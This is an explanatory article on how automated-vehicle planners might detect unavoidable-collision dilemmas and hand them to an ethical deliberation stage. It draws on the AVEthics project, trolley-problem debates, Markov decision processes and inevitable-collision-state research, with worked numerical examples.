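# Ethical deliberation in automated-vehicle dilemmas: detecting them and penalising harm in the planner

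## The planner, its decision process and the idea of an ethical stage

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself, without human supervision, in the conditions its makers designed it for. Its planning software predicts what the people and cars around it will do, then chooses manoeuvres that make progress, obey traffic law and keep a distance from others. Occasionally, every possible manoeuvre leads to a predicted collision, and the choice among them determines who gets hurt and how badly. Some engineers and philosophers want a separate stage of the planner to make that choice by comparing the harm to each person. Much of the detailed work on this idea comes from AVEthics, a French research project.

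Automated vehicles are on the road. The American robotaxi company Waymo serves 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, but it stopped driverless freeway rides in November 2026 and kept to city streets, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Baidu's Apollo Go has reached 28 cities worldwide and runs a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai, according to *百度李彦宏：无人驾驶出租车安全记录大约是人类司机的 10 倍* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

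*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a street scene built in a robot simulator. An AV is travelling in its lane on a two-way street when two pedestrians step out ahead of it. It cannot stop in time, so it starts to pull into the opposite lane, where a car is coming towards it. Barriers line the outer edges of the pavements. The AV can hit the car, the pedestrians or a barrier.

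The pedestrians alone do not create a dilemma. In a run where the oncoming car started 100 metres down the road, the planner steered round them and returned to its lane without hitting anything. To create a dilemma, the researchers had to shift the oncoming car abruptly within a single time step, which suggests that several things must go wrong at once for one to arise.

### Three levels of planning

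Engineers usually divide the driving task into three levels, following a model of human drivers that J. A. Michon published in 1985. The strategic level picks the route. The tactical level chooses manoeuvres to follow that route, given the other road users and the limits of the road. The operational level turns each manoeuvre into steering, braking and acceleration.

In the street scene, the strategic level has already chosen the street, and the operational level will carry out whatever trajectory it receives. The tactical level must therefore decide who bears the risk. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) places the decision there because this level already has to account for nearby road users, so any manoeuvre it selects spreads risk among them.

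Ethical deliberation must also produce an answer the vehicle can execute. In *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, the proposal for AVEthics, Dogan, Chatila and colleagues asked that any ethical decision translate into tangible quantities such as speed, braking, steering movements and the time gap to the vehicle in front. A planner cannot use a principle that can't be expressed in those terms.

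Not every AV has these layers. Tesla uses a single neural network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. This end-to-end design has no separate tactical module where an engineer could add an ethical stage, so the proposals below apply most directly to planners with separate levels.

### The decision process

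De Moura and colleagues built their tactical planner as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard five-part mathematical model of step-by-step choice.

- The states. Each state is one configuration of the AV: two coordinates for its position, plus heading, speed and steering angle. Pedestrians and other cars do not appear in the state. A separate process predicts their movements, which then count in the reward.
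- The actions. The planner can combine three accelerations (slow down, hold speed, speed up) with five rates of turning the steering, which makes fifteen actions.
- The transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Here an action has the intended effect with probability 0.8 and slips to the outcome of either neighbouring steering action with probability 0.1 each. For an action at the end of the range, with only one neighbour, the split is 0.9 and 0.1. These figures are assumptions, not measurements.
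- The reward, a number that the planner receives for each transition. It reflects progress, traffic law and distance from others. A negative reward also goes by the name of cost or penalty.
- The discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Solving an MDP means finding a policy, the rule that gives the action to take in each state. A policy can't simply grab the largest immediate reward, since a quick gain now may leave the vehicle somewhere bad a second later. So the planner first computes a value V(s) for every state s: the best total of discounted rewards it can expect from there on. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

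V(s) = max over a of { Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ] }

Here a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, P is the transition probability and R is the reward. For each action, the sum over all next states gives the probability-weighted average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of s is the highest of these averages.

In an example with invented numbers, an AV approaches two pedestrians and the opposite lane is empty. The planner can either brake or steer round them. Braking carries a penalty of 2 points for lost time, and steering carries a penalty of 5 for crossing into the opposite lane. Let γ be 0.9.

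| Next state | Its value | Chance if the AV brakes | Chance if the AV steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped short of the pedestrians | 8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Past them, in the opposite lane | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Much too close to them | −20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For braking, the average value of the next state is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.2. Multiplying this by the discount factor of 0.9 and adding the immediate reward of −2 gives −2 + 0.9 × 5.2 = 2.68. For steering, the average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and the total is −5 + 0.9 × 7 = 1.3. The value of the state is the larger total, 2.68, so the policy there is to brake.

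The planner also has to compute the values of the next states, which the table takes as given. It applies the Bellman equation to all the states, feeds the results back in, and repeats this until the values barely change between rounds. The 2020 version looks four transitions ahead, which covers two seconds, and the AV uses the result to drive for one second.

The formula de Moura and colleagues use to derive the policy compares only the average values of the next states and leaves out the immediate reward. Anyone reproducing the example with this formula would compare 5.2 with 7, and the AV would swerve. The omission is probably a slip of notation, because *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020), the project's companion paper, keeps the reward in the policy formula.

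If both actions are now certain to lead to a collision, and every collision state has the same value, −100, braking comes to −2 + 0.9 × (−100) = −92 and steering to −5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −95. The planner still chooses to brake, but only because the penalty for lost time is 3 points smaller than the penalty for crossing a line. Neither total depends on who is in the road or how hard the vehicle will hit them.

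De Moura and colleagues warn that criteria meant for common driving could give morally unjustifiable results in a dilemma, which they define as a state in which every action causes an accident. Their algorithm therefore treats dilemmas separately. After the values have converged, the planner goes through the states one by one to fix the policy. It takes the action with the best value unless the state is a dilemma, in which case it calls the ethical deliberation stage, which picks an action based on the harm that each road user can expect.

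### From Goodall's argument to the AVEthics project

Before this algorithm was developed, Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, argued for treating crash decisions as moral ones in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014). He argued first that even a perfectly functioning AV will sometimes crash. For example, if an AV is waiting at a red light with queued vehicles on all sides and a distracted truck driver approaches from behind, no sensor or algorithm can get it out of the way. Goodall was answering people who expected better technology to make the subject unnecessary. A single possible case is enough to refute that view, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

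Second, he argued that some of the decisions before a crash have a moral component. A human driver in an emergency reacts in the moment, under great stress, whereas an AV follows logic that programmers wrote months or years before, with time to think. This makes little difference while a crash is avoidable, because the vehicle takes the safest path, but once injury is certain, the programmers have in effect chosen how it will happen.

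Goodall illustrated the point with a bridge, adapting an example from the writer Gary Marcus. A bus coming the other way veers into the AV's lane. The AV can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving it alone. It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which ends well in the unlikely event that the bus corrects its course and otherwise causes a severe crash for both. To compare the three, Goodall proposed adding up the severity of each possible outcome of a path, weighted by its probability:

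f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X stands for the path, x for an outcome and s for severity. The sum is an average over outcomes, like the one in the Bellman equation, but with severity in place of reward. Goodall thought the probabilities were the harder part technically and the severity function was the harder part morally, because it has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

That difficulty leads to his third argument, that there is no obvious way to write human morality into software. Nobody can foresee every case that fixed rules will have to handle. A vehicle that minimises total damage can end up steering towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. Goodall's own proposal was modest. The vehicle would start with rules that most people accept, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury,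 and would brake and evade wherever the rules conflict or don't cover the situation. Machine learning could be added later, within those rules.

The AVEthics project took up the problem two years later. The French National Research Agency supported it with 149,825 euros over 36 months from September 2016 (Dogan, 2016, *Ethics policy for automated vehicles*). Ebru Dogan of the VEDECOM institute coordinated the project, and the other partners were a robotics laboratory and a philosophy department, both in Paris. In the proposal, Dogan and colleagues cited Goodall's view that when a collision is unavoidable, the aim becomes minimising risk and damage. They planned to specify an artificial ethics for the vehicle, test it in a game linked to a driving simulator, and find out whether the public would accept the results.

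The two 2020 papers mainly accomplish the first aim and the numerical modelling. De Moura and colleagues supplied the planner and three rules for choosing in a dilemma. The companion paper added the Ethical Valence Theory, in which each road user has a claim to safety, and the weight of that claim depends on social acceptability. Neither paper reports any judgements from the public, although acceptability is central to the theory. The 2023 book chapter revised both the planner and the terms used to describe it.

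### What the authors mean by ethical deliberation

In the proposal, Dogan and colleagues wrote that an AV has no sense of ethics but called it a "modular artificial moral agent", modular because it would cover only a limited set of goals. By 2023 Evans and colleagues, with Raja Chatila and the philosopher Stéphane Chauvier on both teams, had rejected the idea of artificial moral agency altogether. They argue that a computer runs algorithms over symbols and numbers whose meaning comes only from programmers and users. Labelling an image "cat", for example, gives it no knowledge of cats. They add that values like dignity don't reduce to computation, and that moral judgement draws on a history and a social context missing from the machine's data. They conclude that a machine cannot make ethical decisions, and they worry that believing it can will lead people to hold it responsible for what happens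 and perhaps to grant it legal personhood.

They still see a place for ethics in the software. They imagine a coffee machine that needs no coin and serves whomever its program selects. Observers notice that it serves young men and never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but people can still see discrimination in what it does. Designers have to limit the effects of anything that acts in public without waiting for a command.

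The first half of this argument is more contestable because it rests on a general claim about what computers can understand. The conclusion about this planner doesn't depend on that claim. Even if some future machine might grasp what dignity is, this one evaluates a formula that people chose. According to the companion paper, the vehicle acts on the principle its designers installed and does not weigh one moral principle against another. "Deliberation" in this literature therefore means a computation, and the moral reasoning is done earlier by the people who decide what the computation should favour.

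Evans and colleagues divide the work of designers, manufacturers and operators in two. One part, structural ethics, concerns how they build and run the system, such as whether a manufacturer discloses the limits of its vehicle or whether a service collects data on road users without their consent. They hold that structural ethics is enough for regular driving, because the AV can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, even if it has to slow down or leave a cyclist more room.

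Tactical ethics applies when the claims conflict. In the street scene, the AV cannot protect its passengers, the people in the oncoming car and the pedestrians all at once, and transparency and privacy protection do not determine whom it should favour. The designers have to supply a rule, and the authors want it to match what the public expects of such a vehicle. They treat moral theory more as a source of ideas than as an authority.

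The two are less separate than they appear. Later, the same chapter also adds weights for different road users to the reward for ordinary driving. The stated reason is that the risk to others must be limited in all situations. A vehicle with that reward would keep further away from some people than from others, even when no collision is expected.

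## What counts as a dilemma situation

The deliberation stage runs only in a dilemma situation, so the definition of that term determines which decisions are made by a rule about harm and which by the ordinary planner. The project's two papers from October 2020 define the term differently.

### Two definitions

De Moura and colleagues define a dilemma situation as a state in which every action available to the AV causes an accident. If any action avoids a collision, the state is not a dilemma, and the planner chooses among the collision-free actions. They exclude traffic offences from the definition to concentrate on unavoidable collisions. The accident doesn't have to involve another person, since hitting a barrier is one of the three accidents in their street scene.

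In the companion paper, Evans and colleagues start from three duties of the vehicle:

- It must not put the lives of its passengers in harm's way.
- It must not put the lives of other road users in harm's way.
- It must follow traffic regulations.

A dilemma situation exists if "one or more of these rules are violated across all possible actions". This could mean that every action breaks the same duty, or only that every action breaks at least one duty. The paper's worked example suggests the second reading. An AV can swerve left into a car, go straight on into a pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. Going straight on keeps the AV in its lane and, in the paper's model, does its passengers no harm. Hitting the wall harms nobody outside the vehicle. No single duty is broken by all three actions, yet the scene still counts as a dilemma in the paper.

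On the looser reading, the definition covers much more than de Moura's. Suppose an AV can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a solid line into an empty lane. Staying in lane breaks the duty to other road users and swerving breaks the duty to follow traffic regulations, so this is a dilemma situation. For de Moura and colleagues it isn't, because the swerve is collision-free. Evans and colleagues also hold that avoiding harm to people takes precedence over the traffic code, so the deliberation stage would be working on a question its designers had already answered. Elsewhere in the paper, Evans and colleagues describe dilemma situations as those in which any possible action harms a road user. This is close to de Moura's narrower definition and, because their method compares harms, suits it better than the three duties do.

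### Moral dilemmas, trolley cases and emergencies

Philosophers often reserve the term "moral dilemma" for a conflict of obligations, in which a person ought to do each of two things, cannot do both, and so does wrong either way. A dilemma situation, by contrast, depends on predicted paths and collisions, and it may pose no moral difficulty. If an AV must either hit a barrier at walking pace or hit a child, few people would hesitate to choose the barrier.

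A hard moral question can also arise outside a dilemma situation. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the AV brakes, the motorcyclist hits and kills the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, he dies and the crowd is safe. Keeling thinks the AV is permitted to brake, because a duty to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would disagree. Under de Moura's definition, the case never reaches the deliberation stage, because braking involves the AV in no collision. Anyone who adopts that definition in effect accepts that the vehicle should be held responsible for the harm it does but not for the harm it lets happen.

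In the original trolley problem, by the philosopher Philippa Foot, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on a track where it will kill five workmen or steer it onto one where it will kill one. Keeling lists four conditions for a trolley case involving an AV: the vehicle must choose between two actions; the outcome of each is known; each action distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties; and the parties' interests cannot all be satisfied. A dilemma situation may meet none of these conditions, because the planner has fifteen actions and only probabilities for their outcomes, and when an AV slides towards the barriers on a deserted road, no other party's interests are at stake.

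In the collision definition, "every action" means every action the planner can consider, so a short list of actions can produce dilemmas that the vehicle itself would not face. For example, an emergency in which hard braking still works is not a dilemma situation, provided that hard braking is on the list. It was not on the list in the simulated dilemma of de Moura and colleagues. Their tables show actions that change the speed by at most 1 m/s², and the AV was travelling at about 4 m/s, so it would need about 8 metres to stop. Braking at 8 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road, would stop it in about 1 metre. Harder braking might not have saved the AV from the oncoming car, which was still moving, but it would have given the AV more ways to avoid the pedestrians.

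### Four test cases

The two definitions give different answers in some borderline cases, and in others the wording doesn't settle the answer.

| Case | Does every action cause an accident? (de Moura and colleagues) | Does every action break a duty? (Evans and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Every action breaks a traffic rule, but none causes a collision | No | Yes |
| One action has a small chance of collision and the rest are certain to collide | Unclear | Unclear |
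| Every action collides, but one causes only a scratch | Yes | Unclear |
| A car can pass a cyclist only by crossing a solid line | No | No |

An example of the first case is an AV on a junction where stopping is illegal, with a lorry blocking its exit and no way round except across a solid line. Under the narrower definition, the ordinary planner compares the penalties for the two offences and picks the option with the lower one. Under the wider definition, the deliberation stage takes over, but it has no basis for choosing because it compares harm to people, and here nobody is harmed whatever the AV does. Evans and colleagues class conflicts between traffic rules as ethical decisions but don't try to resolve them in the paper, adding that the traffic code's own procedures should ideally settle them. Those procedures seem better suited to such conflicts than a comparison of injuries.

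The second case is incomplete because neither paper gives a probability above which an action counts as causing a collision. If the only safe path lies between two that hit a pedestrian, the planner's allowance for steering slips gives even the safe path a 0.2 chance of hitting the pedestrian. Suppose the AV could instead hit a barrier, which would certainly injure its passenger, but only slightly. If the planner counts the safe path as collision-free, there is no dilemma, and the AV takes that path despite the risk to the pedestrian. If the planner counts it as a collision, the deliberation stage decides, and under a rule that puts the pedestrian first, the AV would hit the barrier. The threshold therefore affects who gets hurt, but setting it at zero would put the AV in a dilemma for most of its journey, because almost any manoeuvre near people carries some risk. It is also unclear whether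 a planner can apply any threshold reliably.

In the third case, an AV must either brush against an empty parked car or hit a cyclist. De Moura's definition has no minimum severity, so this is a dilemma situation. Evans and colleagues define harm as something a human suffers, which excludes a scratch on an empty car, but their program registers a collision whenever the outlines of two road users overlap. Any sensible comparison of harm will favour the scratch, but an ordinary planner that gives every collision the same penalty might not. It is therefore safer to count the scratch as a collision and leave the choice to the deliberation stage.

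The cyclist case is not a dilemma under either definition, because the AV can always stay behind. But people who work on AVs find it difficult. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented it to 18 experts, twelve from universities and six from industry. They first asked each expert what an AV should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into thirteen kinds of reason, such as safety, legal compliance, comfort and efficiency. Then they showed a short video in which an AV taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has solid double yellow lines, and the opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in view.

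The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why. Those who expected the AV to follow the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, including time, comfort and the frustration of drivers behind. Some experts also volunteered what the AV ought to do. Only one, the only expert with a background in AV law, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should cross the line, arguing that a long queue creates risks of its own or that a car following closely is stressful for the cyclist, so safety could be a reason for either action. Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews: safety always comes first; where strict compliance gets in the way of comfort or efficiency, the AV should do the practical thing, as long as it remains fully safe; and obeying the law is the default, but limited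 departures from it can be justified.

These interviews are weak support for letting AVs break the law. The interviewers mainly asked for predictions, so only the experts who volunteered a view said what the AV *should* do. Five experts expected a human driver to take over and overtake, which a fully automated vehicle doesn't allow for. One believed that British law permits overtaking a cyclist who is riding below 10 mph, so the experts were not all judging the same legal situation. The paper's text mentions participants from seven countries, but its table lists four. The interviews do establish that informed people see competing values in a scene where no one has to crash.

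In the AVEthics design, the ordinary planner would weigh the penalty for lost time against the penalty for crossing the line, without any ethical stage. In the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) instead uses a supervisory layer that works alongside the existing planner and evaluates its trajectories against human reasons, including in everyday traffic.

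### Are such situations too rare or too artificial to matter?

Keeling reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection that an AV going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face a trolley-style dilemma, and that at speeds where it could face one, it is unlikely to have enough control to decide who gets hurt. The AVEthics simulation gives this some support, since its AV was travelling at about 14 km/h and the researchers had to stage the dilemma. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further, using research on vehicle dynamics to claim that the car's best emergency stop is the optimal response in all such cases, so the car never faces the dilemma.

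The usual reply, which Keeling also gives, is a plausible counterexample, such as Goodall's bus that veers across a bridge into the AV's lane. An emergency stop leaves the AV in the path of the bus. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, likewise expect other road users to make some collisions unavoidable. Such cases are a good answer to the claim about emergency stops, but they are less effective against Himmelreich, who could accept that the bus will hit the AV and still doubt that the AV can do much to control how.

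De Moura and colleagues call dilemmas scarce but certain to occur, and give no rate. Even a very low rate per mile could produce many cases. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so one case every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. This rate is hypothetical, and a measured one would depend on the list of actions and the probability threshold used to define a dilemma. Leaving dilemmas out of the software doesn't prevent them. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* points out that the vehicle will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, whether or not anyone explicitly programmed that reaction.

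Other critics think the focus on crashes misses most of the ethics of driving. Himmelreich, writing for general readers, calls extreme situations a distraction and says that mundane ones, such as how to approach a crosswalk, raise the really hard questions. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) argues that AVs distribute risk among road users in regular traffic too, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid this. Goodall, who made the case for crash ethics in 2014, has also moved towards this view. *More Than Trolleys* (Goodall, 2019) discusses conflicts in which the vehicle has to weigh safety, mobility and legality against each other. The cyclist on the marked road is one of them. If these critics are right, a stage that runs only when a crash is unavoidable will miss most of the decisions that deserve ethical attention, however well it works.

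A separate objection to trolley cases is that they are artificial. According to Keeling, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids hold that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes, so trolley cases, whose outcomes are certain, are a poor guide to real crashes. Keeling replies with the standard formula for choosing under risk, which averages the moral values of the possible outcomes, weighted by the AV's degrees of belief. It has the same form as Goodall's severity formula, with moral value in place of severity. Risk affects only the weights, so trolley cases can still help to work out the values, which have to be decided before they are averaged.

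Keeling adds that a case can be informative even if it never happens, just as the ideal gas law helps to explain how real gases behave although no real gas is ideal. For example, most people would let the driver in Foot's trolley case divert the trolley to kill one person instead of five, but would not let a surgeon kill one patient to save five with the organs. Both choices kill one person to save five, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, and a vehicle built only to minimise harm would not account for it. The argument assumes that intuitions about simplified cases carry over to realistic ones, which Keeling presents as a reasonable hope rather than something he has proved.

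It also gives less support to the AVEthics design than it might seem to. Keeling distinguishes between using trolley cases to find out what matters and writing an algorithm that takes a description of the crash and returns the permitted actions. He accepts as decisive Himmelreich's further objection that such algorithms need explicit rules, while much of current AI relies on neural networks that have none. He also finds it implausible to assume, as these algorithms do, that the AV knows for certain how many people are involved. The AVEthics deliberation stage is close to this kind of algorithm. It allows for actions that don't go as intended, but it treats every road user's position as known.

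## How a planner detects a dilemma

To find out whether every action leads to a collision, the planner has to predict where each action would take the vehicle and check what is in the way. De Moura and colleagues' planner does this by building a tree of possible future states, starting from the vehicle's current state.

### Growing the tree

The root of the tree is the AV's present state, with its position measured at the middle of the rear axle. From there the planner tries all fifteen actions, with accelerations of −1, 0 or 1 m/s² and steering rates of −40, −20, 0, 20 or 40 degrees per second. The vehicle keeps each one up for half a second. To work out where the vehicle ends up, the planner uses a single-track model, which merges the two front wheels into one, does the same with the rear wheels, and assumes that the tyres never slip. Three equations give the rates at which the position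 and direction change:

dx/dt = v · cos θ · cos φ

dy/dt = v · sin θ · cos φ

dθ/dt = (v / l) · sin φ

Here v is the speed, θ the direction, φ the steering angle and l the distance between the axles, which is 2.93 metres in the simulation.

If the AV is driving at 4 m/s with its wheels straight and starts to turn them at 40 degrees per second, its rear axle moves about 2 metres forward and only 8 centimetres sideways in the first half second. After a full second it has moved about half a metre sideways. The fifteen actions need several steps to lead to clearly different places, so the planner applies all of them again to each new state. Four rounds take it two seconds ahead.

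At each step, the planner checks the AV's path against the predicted movements of other road users, which it treats as known. Evans and colleagues model vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, and count any overlap as a collision. In de Moura's simulation, the AV measures 4.85 by 1.65 metres and each pedestrian is a square with sides of 62.5 centimetres.

Neither paper describes the overlap test. A common method, which *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes as an option, checks whether a straight line can pass between the two rectangles. The program projects both rectangles onto four directions, two parallel to the sides of each rectangle. If the projections are separate in at least one direction, the rectangles don't touch.

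The test also has to run often enough. In one of the companion paper's examples, the AV drives at 15 m/s, so it covers 7.5 metres in half a second. An AV of the length given above and a pedestrian together occupy less than 5.5 metres of road. A program that tested for overlap only at the end of each half-second step could find the AV short of the pedestrian at one test and past him at the next, and miss the impact. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* samples the movements every 0.1 seconds, which would be enough here.

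Published descriptions of the algorithm differ on when it discards actions that lead to a collision. In 2020, de Moura and colleagues wrote that the planner discards them while iterating the Bellman equation. In 2023, Evans and colleagues wrote that the same planner keeps them in the equation and removes them only when it fixes the policy. The later account is easier to make sense of, because if the planner discarded every action in a dilemma, the equation would have nothing to maximise there and the state would have no value to pass back to earlier states.

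### Projecting a collision back

An action can avoid a collision for half a second and still leave the AV with no way out. De Moura and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree that has three actions per state instead of fifteen. A tree of that kind might look like this:

- State A, now. Two of the three actions cause a collision within half a second. The third leads safely to state B.
- State B, after 0.5 seconds. Again two actions cause a collision, and the third leads to state C.
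- State C, after 1 second. All three actions cause a collision before 1.5 seconds have passed.

A test that looked only one step ahead would find a dilemma in C and nowhere else. In A it would report a collision-free action, although an AV that takes this action will crash within a second and a half. The algorithm therefore works backwards from C. All of C's actions collide, so C is critical. B's only clear action leads to C, which makes B critical as well, and A's only clear action leads to B. As a rule:

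A state is critical if every action either collides during the next step or leads to a critical state.

States at the end of the horizon have no further steps to test, so the planner has to treat them as uncritical.

The 2020 paper states the rule more loosely. The planner treats a state as critical if it finds that a later state is critical. Taken literally, this would apply even if another action led to safety. Treating a state as critical only when no action leads to safety better fits the paper's definition of a dilemma.

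The planner also passes the information about harm in C back to B and A. The deliberation stage can therefore account for the crash when choosing an action in A, one second before the vehicle reaches C, while a small change of speed or direction can still affect how the crash happens. The branch ends at the collision, after which the model assumes the AV brakes and stops, so the calculation leaves out any second impact. In the companion paper, Evans and colleagues deliberate over a single transition because, they argue, the accident follows immediately, which is true in C but not in A.

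### The cost of looking further

The AV follows each two-second plan for one second before planning again. At that point, even if every prediction was right, only the remaining second of the plan has already passed the test. In one simulated run, that was too short for the AV to complete a swerve, and adding a fifth transition solved the problem.

The fifth transition also raised the total calculation time from 60.1 to 802.4 seconds, a factor of about 13. With fifteen actions per state, an unpruned tree grows by a factor of 15, from 15⁴ = 50,625 branches after four transitions to 15⁵ = 759,375 after five. The time may have grown slightly less than the tree because collisions cut some branches short, or because both runs included about 7 seconds of fixed work, which would account for the whole difference. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

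De Moura and colleagues don't report how many decisions these totals include. If there were twenty, each decision took about 3 seconds with four transitions and 40 seconds with five, but the AV needs a new plan every second. The algorithm as they ran it was almost certainly too slow for a real vehicle.

However, detecting a dilemma takes less computation than computing a whole policy. A single collision-free path shows that the AV is not in a dilemma, so on an open road the search could stop almost at once. Confirming a dilemma requires searching the whole tree. This is quick when every action leads to a collision in the first step, because each collision ends a branch, but slow when the collisions lie near the end of the horizon, where early detection would be most useful.

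De Moura and colleagues suggest following only the most probable next states, or ending the tree when a manoeuvre is complete instead of after a fixed number of steps. Sampling would save a lot of time but weaken the test, because the only way out may lie in a branch the planner skipped.

A longer horizon also changes how often the planner reports a dilemma. Under the rule above, and with the same predictions, extra steps can make an uncritical state critical but never the reverse. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a similar trade-off in a system that hands control to a safety controller when it predicts danger. In that system, a longer horizon could make collisions less likely, but it made the safety controller take over much more often.

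Evans and colleagues recognise that an AV that plans only a short time ahead may look less ethical than one that plans further, but they doubt that its moral responsibilities extend much past the immediate future, especially if longer predictions slow its decisions. This position is reasonable for the remote consequences of a crash but less convincing for detection, where half a second can determine whether the AV gets into a dilemma.

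### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists had already studied the case of an unlimited horizon. In *Inevitable collision states* (2004), Fraichard and Asama defined an inevitable collision state (ICS) as one from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. Steven LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s², it would need about 48 metres to stop.

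The AVEthics test can't prove whether the AV is in an ICS, because it departs from this definition in two ways. It checks only the next two seconds instead of all future time, so it can miss a collision that is already inevitable. It also tries only fifteen actions, so it can report a dilemma when harder braking would avoid the collision.

No computer can check infinitely many trajectories of infinite length, so ICS checkers also approximate. *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle* (Parthasarathi and Fraichard, 2007) uses the same kind of single-track model as AVEthics but chooses the trajectories more carefully. Some of its manoeuvres brake the vehicle to a standstill at a fixed steering angle. The others, one for each moving object, match the object's speed and direction and then copy its movements, since two objects that move identically will never meet. For every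 manoeuvre, the checker works out the set of starting states from which the vehicle would hit something. A state that belongs to all of these sets counts as an ICS.

These manoeuvres remove the need for a fixed horizon. A vehicle that has stopped safely in front of a wall will stay safe from the wall, and one that copies the car ahead will stay clear of that car. Stopping does not guarantee safety from traffic, because an oncoming car can still hit a stationary vehicle. The AV would have to turn round before it could copy an oncoming car. To simplify the scene, the checker treats the vehicle as a point and assumes that moving objects keep a constant speed and direction.

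Because the checker tries only some of the possible manoeuvres, it can label a state an ICS when there is still a way out. For a robot that uses the checker to avoid such states, this error is on the safe side, although too many false labels would leave the robot hardly able to move. The error is more serious for an ethical stage, which would start choosing whom to injure when nobody needed to be hurt. That stage needs evidence that no escape exists, which a failed search through a list of manoeuvres doesn't provide.

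Designers of driver assistance systems face the same problem, since their systems should override the driver only when necessary. *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that the usual criterion, that a collision is "almost inevitable", is ambiguous, and that most motion planners for cars cannot determine conclusively whether an evasive trajectory exists.

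Reachability analysis can show whether a vehicle has any way to avoid a collision. It computes the set of all states the vehicle could reach by a given time, rather than trying trajectories one by one, and removes those that involve a collision. If the calculation can only overestimate this set, and the set is still empty, there is no escape. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) applies this method to mobile robots, which avoids the limits of sampling control inputs, but its algorithm is for static surroundings.

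In traffic, whether a planner detects a dilemma also depends on how freely other road users can move in its prediction. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* restricts accelerations to between −3 and 2 m/s², the range typical of normal driving, because a limit of 10 m/s² would mark nearly every object as a collision risk. A dilemma detector that allowed for every physically possible movement by other road users would similarly report too many dilemmas.

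### A test with probabilities

The alternative is to ask how likely a collision is. A test of this kind needs the probability threshold that the AVEthics papers don't set, here written τ:

The state is a dilemma if p(s) > τ, where p(s) = min over a of P(collision | s, a)

The planner finds the probability of a collision for each action and reports a dilemma if even the lowest is too high. It can use the definition of collision probability in *LAVQA* (2025), which is the probability that the regions occupied by the vehicle and an obstacle overlap.

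In an example with invented numbers, an AV can take five paths, and changing its speed doesn't help. Four would certainly end in a collision. The fifth, slightly to the left, passes between an oncoming car and a pedestrian, and there is a 0.3 chance that the pedestrian will step into the gap. The planner allows for steering errors as usual.

| Action | Chance of collision on the intended path | Chance of collision including slips |
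|---|---|---|
| Far left | 1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.44 |
| Straight on | 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.93 |
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| Far right | 1 | 1 |

The lowest probability is 0.44. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the situation is not a dilemma and the ordinary planner steers for the gap. A threshold of 0.4 would make it a dilemma, and the deliberation stage would take over.

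The planner can also project later collisions back to this state. Suppose the AV gets through the gap but then faces a 0.5 chance of collision in the next half-second, whatever it does. The intended path now has a total risk of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and steering left has a risk of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 = 0.72. The other actions are still worse, so the state is now a dilemma under either threshold. Risk accumulates with every step, so a threshold chosen for a half-second horizon would be too strict for a two-second horizon.

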